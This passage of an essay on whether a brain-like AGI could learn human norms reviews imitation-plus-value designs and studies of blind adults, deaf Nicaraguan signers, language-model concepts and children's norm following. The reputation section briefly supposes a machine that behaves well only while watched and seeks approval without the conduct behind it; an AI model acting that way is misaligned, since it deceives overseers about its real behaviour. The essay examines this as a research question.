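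Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which Alice hears Bob say something odd. Normally she might ask what he is talking about, but a module installed in her brain makes her say what Bob said whenever she is in the same situation. Byrnes thinks the module would hinder her learning and understanding. Predicting what Bob would say does help her, but she can do that without saying it herself.

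The reply succeeds against a reflex that Alice can't override, but Greenblatt said he had something else in mind. Language models trained on varied computer code written by other people get better at many other tasks, so imitation evidently gives them more than phrases to repeat. A machine could also use imitation to get started or to suggest actions, while remaining able to reject those suggestions. The thought experiment doesn't show that using imitation this way would make the machine less intelligent.

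Whether the hybrid would still be brain-like depends on the job its language model does:

- If the language model only forecasts what people will say and do, it is part of the world model. The machine is fully brain-like, and it gets knowledge from the text without getting habits.
- If the language model suggests actions and a value function chooses among them, the machine still acts on its values, but human habits influence which options it considers.
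- If the language model's output is the action, and the brain-like parts merely help it learn or remember, Byrnes's argument about reading hardly applies, because the machine still turns predictions into behaviour.

A machine that gets suggestions from a language model seems the most interesting case for upbringing. It could start with the manners of the people it had read about and then keep learning from reward, as a brain-like AGI is supposed to.

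### Would the copied habits last?

A standard formula for combining habits with values shows what could happen to those manners:

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(V(a)/β)

Here π₀(a) is the probability that the language model suggests action a, V(a) is the value the machine assigns to a, and π(a) is the probability that the machine takes it. The symbol ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1. A larger β gives habit more influence.

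Suppose the language model gives waiting in the queue a probability of 98 per cent and pushing in 2 per cent. The machine's reward function gives no weight to disapproval, so pushing in is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. With β at 1, the machine pushes in about 5 per cent of the time, and most people would think it polite. But it behaves this way only when it has little to gain from pushing in. If pushing in is worth 10, perhaps because the machine is in a great hurry, it pushes in 99.8 per cent of the time.

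Human-like behaviour may not last long even when little is at stake. MuZero trains its suggestions on the results of its own planning, so each round of planning changes the suggestions for the next. If the hybrid did the same, the odds of pushing in would multiply by about 2.7 each round. It would push in 53 per cent of the time after four rounds and 98 per cent after eight. Developers could prevent this by never updating the original suggestions, but the hybrid would still push in when the stakes were high, and it would improve more slowly at everything else.

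An agent that learns only by trying things might keep a good habit by luck, because it can't discover that pushing into a queue saves time if it never does it. A planner has less of this protection, since it can imagine pushing in, predict that it will save time, and value the plan highly before ever trying it.

The habit strengthens if the reward function supports it even slightly. For the agent that gives disapproval a weight of 2, pushing in was worth −0.6. With that value, the chance of pushing in falls from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent after four rounds. So imitation could give a machine good habits from the start, and a modest social reward could maintain them, provided that it also counts imagined disapproval.

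Existing language models are slightly encouraging, since some tendencies from pretraining survive later training, but they don't keep learning from reward throughout their lives, as a brain-like AGI would. Go is a less encouraging precedent. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became stronger. Greenblatt's commercial argument for imitation is therefore most convincing for early systems. Once a brain-like machine could learn faster without human examples, its developers would need a reason other than performance to keep using those examples.

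## How much of the human stock of concepts can be learned from text

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to understand what offends people better than most people do, and Millidge thinks that teaching a machine human concepts is the easy part. Both may be right, but a machine could read about promises for years and still have a thin or distorted idea of what a promise is. Nobody can test this on a brain-like AGI, so the closest evidence comes from people who grew up without sight or without a language, and from language models, which have learned mostly from words.

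### Colour and animals for people born blind

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He reasoned that someone blind from birth might learn to call marigolds yellow but believe that yellow was their texture. If he was right, a machine that had learned only from text would be worse off, since it would understand every word for something in the physical world only as well as the blind person understands "yellow".

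*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), from Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University, compared 20 people born blind with two sighted groups, of 20 and 35 people. In one task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers calculated how closely the groups' piles matched, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. They also scored how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, giving higher scores to short descriptions that most people shared.

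| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | Ease of putting it into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on animals' colour, although colour is the easiest feature to describe. If they had learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues think blind people mostly worked out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Somebody who knows that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but can't infer its colour.

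The participants' mistakes support this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while nearly all the sighted participants said skin. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich differs most in shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, while most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. The same kind of inference led more than half of the blind participants to say correctly that sharks have scales, as fish generally do. Three quarters of the sighted participants said skin, but sharks have very fine scales.

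The group next studied understanding rather than particular facts. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that people born blind reason about colour much as sighted people do. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), they know that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Emma Barratt reports in the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that they could also make inferences about completely new objects from the category alone. The researchers think the blind participants almost certainly learned this from language.

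So language seems to have given blind people a good understanding of how colour works, but patchy knowledge of which things are which colour. That is encouraging for a machine that learns norms by reading, because understanding why people keep promises would help it in situations that no book describes. But it could also make mistakes like the one about hippos. For example, if it had learned that taking things without asking is stealing, it might conclude that picking up a pen from a colleague's desk is theft.

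The comparison is too favorable to the machine, because blind people can touch and hear. Kim and colleagues can't fully exclude a version of Locke's explanation, in which shape is easier for blind people to learn because they have felt round and flat things. A machine that had only read would have no such experience to connect with the words.

### Beliefs that nobody can see

Norms depend on people's beliefs, which nobody else can see. A man who walks off with your umbrella has stolen it if he knows it is yours, but has made a mistake if he believes it is his. Telling these apart requires understanding that people can have false beliefs. Psychologists test this understanding by having a child watch someone leave a room, moving an object while that person is away, and asking the child where the person will look for it. Most children answer correctly by four or five.

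Deaf people in Nicaragua have given researchers a way to study what language contributes to human concepts. In the 1970s the country opened a school for deaf children, who had no shared language, and the pupils made up a simple system of signs. Younger children who arrived later developed it into a full language, with verbs such as "think" and "know" that the first pupils rarely used.

In 2001, Pyers and Senghas tested eight signers from the first group of pupils and ten from the second (*Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, 2009). Participants described short videos designed to get them to talk about what the characters were thinking, and completed picture stories. In one story that Scientific American describes, two boys put a toy under a bed, one boy leaves, and the other moves the toy. Participants had to choose between a picture of the returning boy looking under the bed and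 one of him looking in the new place.

Only people who used signs for thinking and knowing passed the false-belief test. All of them were in the younger group, even though the older signers were adults with decades of social experience. Two years later, many of the older signers had learned such signs, partly by talking to the younger ones, and now passed. Tager-Flusberg (2011), in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, calls this conclusive evidence that language helps to cause the understanding of false beliefs. The evidence is better described as strong, because the study had 18 people and didn't control for what else changed in those two years.

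*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) describes a more extreme case, that of four deaf Nicaraguan adults, aged 26 to 35, who had never learned a conventional language and communicated with their hearing families through home-made gestures. All four could identify what another person saw from the opposite side of a table, and they did as well as the comparison groups on harder tests of visual perspective. But they failed the false-belief tasks, even in versions that needed very little language. Lack of schooling doesn't seem to explain the failure, since hearing Nicaraguans with almost no schooling did better, though not all of them passed.

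These four adults had watched people all their lives, and had taken part in family life, without acquiring a concept that most five-year-olds have. If a brain-like AGI learned mainly by watching videos of people, as Byrnes suggests it could, the videos would need to include people talking, or the AGI would also need to read.

Grammar is plausibly one reason why language helps people understand false beliefs. "Fred thought that Mary was sleeping" can be true even if Mary was awake, so the sentence separates Fred's belief from the facts. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reviews studies of deaf children with delayed language, in which vocabulary and a grasp of such sentences predicted how well the children understood false beliefs. Novels and court reports often contain sentences like this, so text is a good source for the concept of false belief.

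The evidence from deaf people calls for caution. Tager-Flusberg points out that toddlers will look towards the right place while giving the wrong answer aloud, and nobody had checked whether the older signers did the same. The signers might have had some understanding that language later made available for explicit reasoning. *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?* (Begby, 2023) challenges the use of false-belief tasks as evidence about deaf people's minds. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study of young deaf adults in which neither sign language ability nor the age at which they learned to sign predicted how well they understood other minds, but the study's format was probably written, which may have biased its results.

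### What language models recover without senses

Language models come closer to a machine that only reads. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the models' concepts with people's for about 4,442 English words, using two existing collections of human ratings. In one, 829 people had rated qualities such as how good or bad, how exciting and how easy to picture each thing is. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience each thing through six kinds of sensation, including feelings inside the body, and through actions of five body parts. For example, they rated how much they experience a flower by smelling it or with their torso.

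The researchers put the same questions to four models from OpenAI and Google. At first the models replied that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers asked how much people experience each thing. The answers therefore reflect what the models had learned about people's experience.

GPT-4's ratings of how good or bad things are had a correlation of 0.93 with the human averages, and GPT-3.5, which was trained only on text, reached 0.90. For ratings of how much people experience things with their hands and arms, GPT-4 reached 0.66. Averages don't show how much people differ, so Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with an individual person less well than another person did. In 16 of 28 comparisons on general qualities, they found no evidence that the model agreed less well. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions,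 and all six involved GPT-4.

People may write less about how they move, in which case more text or some video could fill the gap. Or concepts of action may depend on having a body. Xu and colleagues mention both explanations, but their data don't show which is right. Training on images does seem to help models learn sensory features. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on pictures as well as text, improved most over text-only models on visual features and on features related to vision, such as touch. But these models also differed in other ways that their developers haven't made public, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the pictures.

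The OpenAI models' ratings date from 2023, but Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed about as well as GPT-4 and had the same weakness on finer details of sensation and movement. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites work that partly remedied this weakness by training models further on some of the human ratings, which made them substantially better at judging the rest. If this holds more widely, a machine that had read a great deal might need only a modest amount of other experience to correct its concepts.

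### Where moral and social concepts fall

Xu and colleagues' study bears on moral concepts only indirectly, because they didn't ask anyone to rate how fair, honest or cruel things are. They found no credible evidence that abstract words as a group were easier or harder for language models than concrete ones. Their results therefore don't support expecting models to learn "justice", one of their example words, well because it is abstract. The models' performance depended on the kind of feature being rated. For example, a model can be very good at judging how bad an injury is and worse at judging how much it involves the legs.

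How much of a moral concept can be learned from text depends on which features it mostly consists of. Nobody can see a promise, for example, so sighted people have little advantage over blind people in learning what one is. To understand promises, a learner has to know who said what to whom, what the other person now expects, what counts as an excuse for breaking a promise, and how people regard someone who breaks one without an excuse. People constantly put all of this into words, partly because they need words to make promises. Property, fairness, blame and turn-taking are similar.

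Guilt is a mixed case. Text conveys that it is unpleasant, what causes it and what people do to get rid of it. But guilt also has a physical side, perhaps a sinking feeling. On some sensations, including those inside the body, three of the four models agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. GPT-4 came close to the human level on feelings inside the body. Since GPT-4 has no body, this suggests that writers describe these feelings fairly well.

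A machine that learns from text is most likely to miss the norms for movement and touch. A friendly slap on the back and an aggressive one may differ only in force and timing, and few people have written the difference down. A machine that communicated only by text might not need to know it, but one with arms, working next to the carpenter, could frighten her while believing it was being friendly.

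So text seems to convey well most of what an agent needs to recognise a broken promise or an unfair share. This is an inference from studies of hippos, hidden toys and word ratings. An experiment on moral concepts that separated what people read from what they live through would be a useful test.

### The reading budget

A concept may be present in human text and still be out of reach for a learner that needs too many examples. Suppose a brain-like AGI reads at 250 words a minute, about as fast as an adult, for ten hours a day. It gets through

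250 × 60 × 10 = 150,000 words a day,

which is about 55 million words a year and 1.1 billion in 20 years. If a book has 100,000 words, that is 11,000 books. At the thousandfold speed-up that Byrnes uses as an illustration, it would take about a week.

Language models are trained on far more text. Fyshe (2025), in *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, puts the amount at more than a trillion words, which would take the ten-hour-a-day reader about 18,000 years, or 18 years even at the thousandfold speed-up. A brain-like AGI would therefore have to learn from much less text than a language model does, unless many copies could read at once and merge what they learned.

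Fyshe says a trillion words is 1,000 times as many as a typical 13-year-old has experienced, which implies a billion words for the child. This looks much too high. The child would have had to take in about 210,000 words every day since birth, or 14 hours a day at 250 words a minute. If we assume 20,000 words a day instead, the total is 95 million.

| Learner | Words |
|---|---|
| Child of 13, at an assumed 20,000 words a day | 95 million |
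| Child of 13, as Fyshe's comparison implies | 1 billion |
| Ten-hour-a-day reader after 20 years | 1.1 billion |
| Language model | more than 1 trillion |

On either figure, the machine reads at least as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered, and perhaps eleven times as many. A child of that age uses language well and knows most everyday norms. A machine that learned as efficiently from words could therefore learn those norms from its reading, with text left over for contract law, medical ethics and the manners of other centuries.

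Efficiency matters for learning rare norms. If writers mention a point of etiquette once in every ten million words, the reader sees it about 110 times in 20 years, while a language model sees it at least 100,000 times. A learner that needed a dozen examples could learn the norm from either amount of text, but one that needed a thousand would need the larger amount.

Engineers are trying to reduce the amount of text that language models need. The BabyLM challenge, which held its second round in 2024, asks teams to train the best model they can on a fraction of the usual data. Fyshe describes it as a way to encourage more creative training methods, inspired by babies. A successful method might also be useful for the world model of a brain-like AGI.

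### Children don't learn by reading

A learner that only read might not be as efficient as a child. Adults talk to small children in short, simple sentences about toys, food and whatever else is in view, often with exaggerated faces and voices. When a father says "give Anna her cup back", the child can see the cup, Anna and her outstretched hand, which helps the child work out what he means. Fyshe reports that babies first learn words that matter to them, like "mommy" and "hi", while language models first learn common words like "on" and "his". A child may learn more from each of its hundred million words because it hears them with so many other cues to their meaning.

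Children also choose what to learn about. At an event that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported on in 2025, the psychologist Laura Schulz said that babies decide from the start what to look at and for how long, and that children later ask questions and pay attention to what others know. She compared the gap between the amount of data GPT-4 gets and the amount a child gets to the gap between the population of Tokyo and the number of people in the room. A brain-like AGI could get some of the same advantage from choosing what to read. It could put down a book that had nothing new in it, look up a word it didn't understand, or read three accounts of the same quarrel.

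A further difficulty is that children may be born prepared to learn. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist who spoke at the same event, thinks evolution prepares them in ways that have very little to do with language. If the cortex is the general-purpose learning algorithm that Byrnes describes, a machine with the same algorithm should have most of a child's learning efficiency. If Pinker is right that the cortex has much more built in, engineers would have to supply what evolution did, or make up for it with more data. Engineers can sometimes supply it. An MIT team gave a program a built-in method for inferring what an agent is trying to do, and entered it in a competition for machines with infant-like common sense. The program succeeded on 98 per cent of the tasks, though these were far simpler than working out what somebody owes a friend.

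### What goes unwritten and what text distorts

Writers leave out what they expect readers to know. A guide for visitors might explain that people in Britain queue, but not that a woman who steps aside to pick up her glove keeps her place, or that a man leaning against the wall nearby isn't in the queue. Readers can infer much of this if they understand what queues are for, and the blind participants' reasoning about colour shows how much people can infer this way. But readers will tend to get an exception wrong when it follows from nothing more general, as with hairless hippos.

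Text also gives a misleading picture of how often things happen. Imagine that people keep 98 per cent of their promises, and that someone writes about one kept promise in a thousand but one broken promise in ten. The share of promises in the text that are broken is then

(0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.001) = 0.67

A machine that took books as a fair sample of life would probably overestimate how often people break their promises, because it is hard to plot a novel in which everyone keeps their word. The error could also affect its conduct, since a machine that wanted to fit in might decide that breaking promises was normal.

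A good world model could correct for some of this. Characters in novels are shocked by betrayal, which would be strange if it happened two times out of three, and diaries and business letters record many kept promises without comment. Language models seem to cope well with the problem when judging how good or bad things are, given the 0.93 correlation with human ratings. Correcting for the effects of argument may be harder, because people write most about the norms they disagree on and often describe their opponents' values unfairly. A reader could learn many positions on a divisive question and very little about the ordinary courtesy that both sides take for granted. Conversation would help here, since the machine could ask people about their norms directly.

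First-hand emotion is the most uncertain item. A brain-like AGI without anything like shame could learn from memoirs when people feel ashamed, what they do about it and which remarks make it worse. Bedny's work on colour suggests that this knowledge could be deep. But people who know about something at second hand may use that knowledge less. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early blind people also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. If shame works the same way, a machine could correctly judge whether a remark was humiliating when asked, but fail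 to consider the question before making the remark.

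## How children come to follow norms, and when knowing a norm fails to move people

Three-year-olds who have just learned a game's rules will often correct the next player who breaks them, even though nobody has asked them to and they gain nothing obvious from it. If children usually take on norms like this, learning a norm may bring some wish to see people follow it, and Byrnes's separation of knowledge from motive would start to look artificial. But in other experiments, some children could say what they ought to do and then didn't do it.

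Nobody designed these experiments to test the four positions, and most of the experiments are older than the essays that set the positions out. So a result can count in a position's favor if the position makes it unsurprising, but not as a successful forecast.

### A puppet who plays the game wrong

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested whether young children treat the rules of a game as binding on other people. In a game called daxing, an adult used a small bat to push a building block across a styrofoam board until it fell into a gutter. The adult also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. After the child had taken a turn, a puppet named Max said he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In the control version, the adult showed both actions without calling either of them daxing or a mistake, and Max said only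 that he was going to show the child something before he tipped the board.

The first study had 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. The three-year-olds said things like "It does not go like this!" far more often when tipping the board was a mistake. The two-year-olds seldom said such things, but they also objected more to mistakes if we count commands such as "Take the stick!" as objections.

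The second study, with another 24 children of each age, taught the same game in both versions and changed only Max's announcement. He built something with the blocks each time, having said either that he wanted to dax or that he would rather build. The children protested much more when he had said he was daxing, so they understood that the rule applies only to somebody who is playing. (The two-year-olds had easier games and again mostly gave orders.)

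The view that prediction is enough explains this result well. In the theory of Leibo and colleagues, people do what someone like them would do in the situation. Adults often correct mistakes in front of children, so a child who acted this way would correct Max, and would leave him alone when he was only building. Byrnes would say that children enforce rules because of Approval Reward. Heyes could attribute it to the two or three years of smiles children have received for doing things the accepted way. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't vary what the children gained by correcting Max.

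The children also gave up nothing by correcting the puppet, Max, and only had to get over their shyness. Those who had helped Max with simple tasks in a warm-up were more likely to protest later (a correlation of 0.46). Some of those who kept quiet may well have noticed the mistake.

Other researchers doubt that the protests have much to do with social norms. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, examine what this method can and can't tell us about early understanding of norms. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game aren't social norms. This seems reasonable, since someone who breaks the rules of daxing is just not daxing, while someone who pushes into a queue makes other people wait. Rakoczy and colleagues themselves say that games may be a special case compared with serious matters like property.

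### From one odd action to a rule

When children learned daxing, an adult told them which action was right. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) left out this instruction in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*. A three-year-old watched an adult pull two objects out of a bag, laugh in surprise and do something pointless, such as using one object to push the other forward. A puppet then got the same result in a different way.

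An adult demonstrated the action to some children. Others happened to see a stranger at the next table do it, either deliberately or by accident ("Oops!"). The first experiment used objects from the adult's own bag. The second used junk from a rubbish bag, such as bark and crumpled paper, so that nothing about the objects suggested a proper use. Each experiment had 48 children, 16 for each kind of action, and each child had four chances to protest. The table gives the average number of protests per child.

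| What the child saw | Objects from the adult's bag | Junk from a rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration for the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| A stranger's deliberate action | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| A stranger's accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In a study by Schmidt and colleagues, children watched a stranger push a broken snail shell with a piece of wood, and some of them objected when a puppet did it differently. The researchers say the children went from "is" to "ought" in a single step. This conflicts with Byrnes's example of the queue, in which an observer who watches Ahmed learns only "is" facts.

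Byrnes can reasonably answer that the children have social drives, which his observer lacks. Schmidt and colleagues, who found what may be the quickest known case of absorbing a norm, suggest that children infer norms so readily partly because they are motivated early on to identify with their cultural group. They don't say whether that motive is inborn. The accident condition also fits Byrnes's view. The stranger's movement and its result were the same, but few children treated the accident as the way to do things, which we wouldn't expect from a mechanism that turned every observation into behaviour.

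Shard theory has more trouble explaining how quickly the children learned the norm, because nobody had rewarded them for this particular action. Pope and Turner would have to say that earlier rewards had built a general habit of doing things the way grown-ups do, which is plausible for a three-year-old. Leibo and colleagues could give a similar explanation based on prediction.

The result is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Even after a deliberate action with junk, the children protested only about one time in five. Schmidt and colleagues think some were too shy, and say that such rates are normal for this kind of study. But they also counted it as protest when a child told an adult "He does it differently!", which a child could say without thinking the action was wrong. And they measured only how the children responded to the puppet, though someone can insist that others do things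 properly without being willing to give anything up to do so herself.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Children also copy actions that serve no purpose, which psychologists call over-imitation. For example, after watching an adult tap a jar with a feather and then unscrew the lid, a child who wants what is inside taps the jar too. Chimpanzees skip such steps when they can see that the steps have no effect. Over-imitation looks like the best evidence that people copy what they see others do without needing a reason.

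Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried hard to stop children from copying an adult's useless steps. They trained 63 children aged three to five to spot "silly" steps, and praised them for it. An experimenter then got a toy turtle out of a largely transparent puzzle box, using one step that helped and one that plainly didn't, and left the room. The children still performed the useless step far more often than 62 others who hadn't watched the adult, and who mostly opened the box efficiently.

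The experimenter then told the children that the study was over and asked them to check quickly, as a favour, whether the turtles were back in the boxes. On two of the three boxes, the children copied the useless steps about as often as before. On the third they did so less often, but still four times as often as children who had seen no demonstration. Another 29 children heard a direct warning not to do anything "silly and extra", but it made no measurable difference.

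Lyons and colleagues conclude that the children copied the useless steps because they had come to believe the steps were necessary, not because they wanted to please anybody. To test this, the researchers used a box in two halves, with the useless step on one half and the turtle in the other. When a connecting piece joined the halves, children copied the step. When nothing joined them, so that the step would have had to work at a distance, children performed it no more often than those who hadn't seen it done.

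If this explanation is right, over-imitation is a mistake about how boxes work and tells us little about norms. The child wants the turtle and copies what she thinks is the way to get it, as in Byrnes's example of the apple in the cabinet. The children were also willing to improve on the adult's method. The experimenter used an awkward handle to give a metal basket a useless turn, and 78 per cent of the children who copied the turn found an easier way to do it.

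Adults copy useless steps too. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo, and a researcher posing as a visitor opened it with some needless steps. Most of the children and adults who watched copied all of these steps, though they didn't know they were in an experiment and were under no pressure to copy. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* notes that adults copy useless steps more faithfully than preschool children do. Adults should be better at seeing that a step does nothing, so a mistake about causes is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a rival account, in which people copy the step because they think everyone ought to do it.

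The zoo result is the best evidence in this group for the view that prediction is enough, because visitors copied what they had just seen another visitor do, even with nobody there to please. But copying took only a few extra seconds at an exhibit, so the result is weak evidence that prediction is enough when following a norm means giving up something one wants.

### Four scented stickers

In *I Should but I Won't* (2013), Smith, Blake and Harris tested whether children follow a norm of sharing when it means giving up something of their own. At the Boston Museum of Science, they gave 102 children aged three to eight four scented smiley-face stickers each. Fifty-eight of them could share their stickers with another child who would come to the museum later, while the other 44 only said how many they *should* share. In a second study, another 59 children predicted how many they *would* share.

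| Age | Should share | Would share | Did share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 |

Children of every age thought they should give away about half their stickers, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds came close to doing so. The table's three columns come from different children, so it can only compare groups. However, the children who really shared also said afterwards what another child should give. Among them, 70 per cent of the three- and four-year-olds had given less than the amount they named, against 24 per cent of the oldest group. Only 11 children in the youngest group had real stickers to share, so that group's exact figures don't mean much.

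Weak willpower does not seem to explain why the younger children failed to share fairly. If it did, they should have expected to share fairly and then given in to temptation, but they predicted that they would keep most of the stickers. They also took a test of self-control in which they had to say "night" to a picture of the sun and "day" to a picture of the moon. Once the researchers allowed for age, the scores did not predict how much a child shared. The younger children also thought that the rule applied to them. When three- and four-year-olds explained how much they should share, 90 per cent of the reasons that the researchers could classify were about fairness or kindness. When children of that age explained what they had actually given, only 20 per cent were, and the rest were things like wanting to keep all the stickers. Among five- and six-year-olds, the figures were 100 and 47 per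 cent.

Smith and colleagues conclude that what changes with age is the weight children give to the norm, and that its content stays the same. This is the difference between *p* and *w* in the example of the queue. Suppose each sticker is worth 1 to a child, and each sticker that brings the split closer to even is worth *w* to her. Giving one away then changes the value of her position by

w − 1

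until the split is even. A child with *w* below 1 should keep everything, and a child with *w* above 1 should give two. Real children aren't so tidy, but 24 of the 58 gave nothing, and those who gave anything gave about 2.1 stickers on average.

Byrnes and people who want to build in social drives would have expected a gap like this, since they think an agent can know a norm without being moved by it. The view that values come from culture can explain why the gap closes. An eight-year-old has been rewarded far more often than a four-year-old for sharing when it meant giving up something she wanted. On Millidge's account, the four-year-old hasn't yet learned to associate the bad feeling with keeping all the stickers. But the experiment doesn't show whether *w* rises because of what happens to children in those years or because their social drives mature.

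The result is a problem for the view that prediction is enough. Children also guessed how many stickers another child had shared with them, and the three- and four-year-olds guessed 2.82 on average. If they had done what they expected of another child, they would have given away more than half of their stickers, but they gave away an eighth. Their guesses may have been hopeful, since they were the ones receiving the stickers. Leibo and colleagues could also say that each child predicts what *she* will do from memories of having kept things before. That would fit the children's accurate predictions about themselves, but it wouldn't explain why she kept things in the first place.

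Paulus and Schmidt's *The early development of the normative mind* describes how children begin early both to understand norms and to be motivated by them. The sticker results suggest that when following a norm means giving something up, children can understand it years before they are motivated enough to follow it.

### Watched by another child

One of Byrnes's main worries is a machine that behaves well only while somebody is watching, and five-year-olds are a little like this. In *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations* (2012), Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello gave 96 five-year-olds a sheet each, with places for five stickers. In the stealing task, each child received only four stickers, but the missing one, a star, was within reach on an absent child's sheet. In the helping task, each child had a spare star that the absent child needed. Half of the children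 did their task alone, and the other half in front of an unfamiliar child from the same day-care centre.

Each child had three trials. Children who were alone stole on 24 per cent of trials, compared with 4 per cent for those who were watched, or roughly 17 thefts against 3. Children helped on 11 per cent of trials when alone and 28 per cent when watched, but that difference could more easily be due to chance.

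The onlooker made a difference, so for some of these children the thought of disapproval evidently weighs less than real disapproval does. Nobody would know how much weight to give it in a machine. Still, the children who were alone left the star where it was about three times out of four. This isn't clear evidence of honesty, because the experimenter was due back, and a child with four stickers who had filled five places would have had to explain the fifth.

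The 14 chimpanzees in the study behaved much the same whether or not a high-ranking male was watching. They helped another chimpanzee get food on 34 per cent of trials when watched and 36 per cent when not, and they "stole" on 20 and 23 per cent. This fits the view that humans are born with a drive for approval, but the comparison with children isn't very close. A chimpanzee that stole only pulled the food out of the other's reach and got nothing for itself, while a child who stole got the sticker she wanted. The chimpanzees also hadn't grown up with language or human praise, so Heyes could attribute much of the difference to culture. Leibo and colleagues could say that children copy how they have seen people behave in front of others.

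A concern for reputation may start before age five. According to *Early Reputation Management*, three-year-olds are more generous after seeing images of eyes. Engelmann and colleagues had chosen five-year-olds because children can first think about what others think of them at about that age. If three-year-olds respond to a picture of eyes, something much simpler than this ability may partly explain their generosity, perhaps a detector of a kind engineers could already write.

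Children also discover that one can get the approval without the generosity. Klafka and Liszkowski (2021), in *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds*, let 55 children share stickers in private and then had other children ask them, in a staged video call, how many they had given. They claimed more than they had given. It is the same trouble that Byrnes foresees for a machine that wants Hugh to think well of it. *Being honest won’t pay* adds that seven-year-olds begin to predict that others will lie for the sake of their reputation, while five-year-olds don't. So children seem to use this trick before they expect it of anyone else, which is odd if people mostly do what they predict that people like them will do. (A child's brain might make predictions that she can't yet report in an interview.)

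Concern for reputation explains at most part of the increase in sharing between ages three and eight at the museum, where children chose what to do with their stickers in front of the experimenter. Smith and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which older children still shared more when they chose in private or while the experimenter covered her eyes.

### Eight societies

The children in most of these studies came from German day-care centres or a museum in Boston, so the findings might not apply to children elsewhere. *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2020) compared eight very different societies. What members of a society judged to be the correct norm predicted how generously its adults behaved. Children's responsiveness to new norms developed similarly in all eight societies. As this responsiveness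 grew in middle childhood, children's behaviour began to differ from one society to another.

That timing agrees with the sticker results. It also suggests that culture supplies the content of the norms, while something common to all eight societies makes children start to act on them. People who favour inborn social drives plus upbringing would expect this pattern. House and colleagues attribute it to a universally developing psychology for responding to norms.

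Heyes would resist calling that psychology inborn. Adults everywhere talk to children about what one ought to do, and this shared experience could produce the same schedule. Memory and reasoning also improve in middle childhood in every society. The schedule is harder to explain if children learn norms through rewards alone, because eight very different societies would then have to reward children on much the same timetable. The view that prediction is enough easily explains why adults do what their neighbours think right, but it gives no obvious reason to expect children to know a norm of sharing several years before they follow it.

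### People who know the rules and don't mind breaking them

Byrnes's sociopaths were only a few people he knew, but psychologists have studied such people more systematically. They use the term psychopathy for a personality disorder that involves callousness, manipulation, and a lack of guilt and empathy. On Byrnes's account, psychopathic people should know about as well as anyone what others consider wrong, but differ in how much this knowledge moves them.

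An influential early finding counted against him. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes a study by James Blair in which psychiatric patients legally classified as having psychopathic disorder struggled to tell moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking out of turn. If that finding were a complete account, psychopathy would be partly a failure to learn the concepts, and so a poor model of a machine that has read everything.

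Later studies have mostly given people dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save five. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* states its finding in its title, and cites Cima and colleagues among those who found that psychopathy made no difference to people's decisions. Others found that psychopathic people were more willing to sacrifice the one. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) by Marshall and colleagues, which found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgement.

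A small relationship supports Byrnes's argument, since the difference in conduct is much larger. But these dilemmas are a strange test of whether someone knows right from wrong, because society hasn't agreed on whether one may kill one person to save five. People's answers also tend to mix what they think others accept with what they accept themselves.

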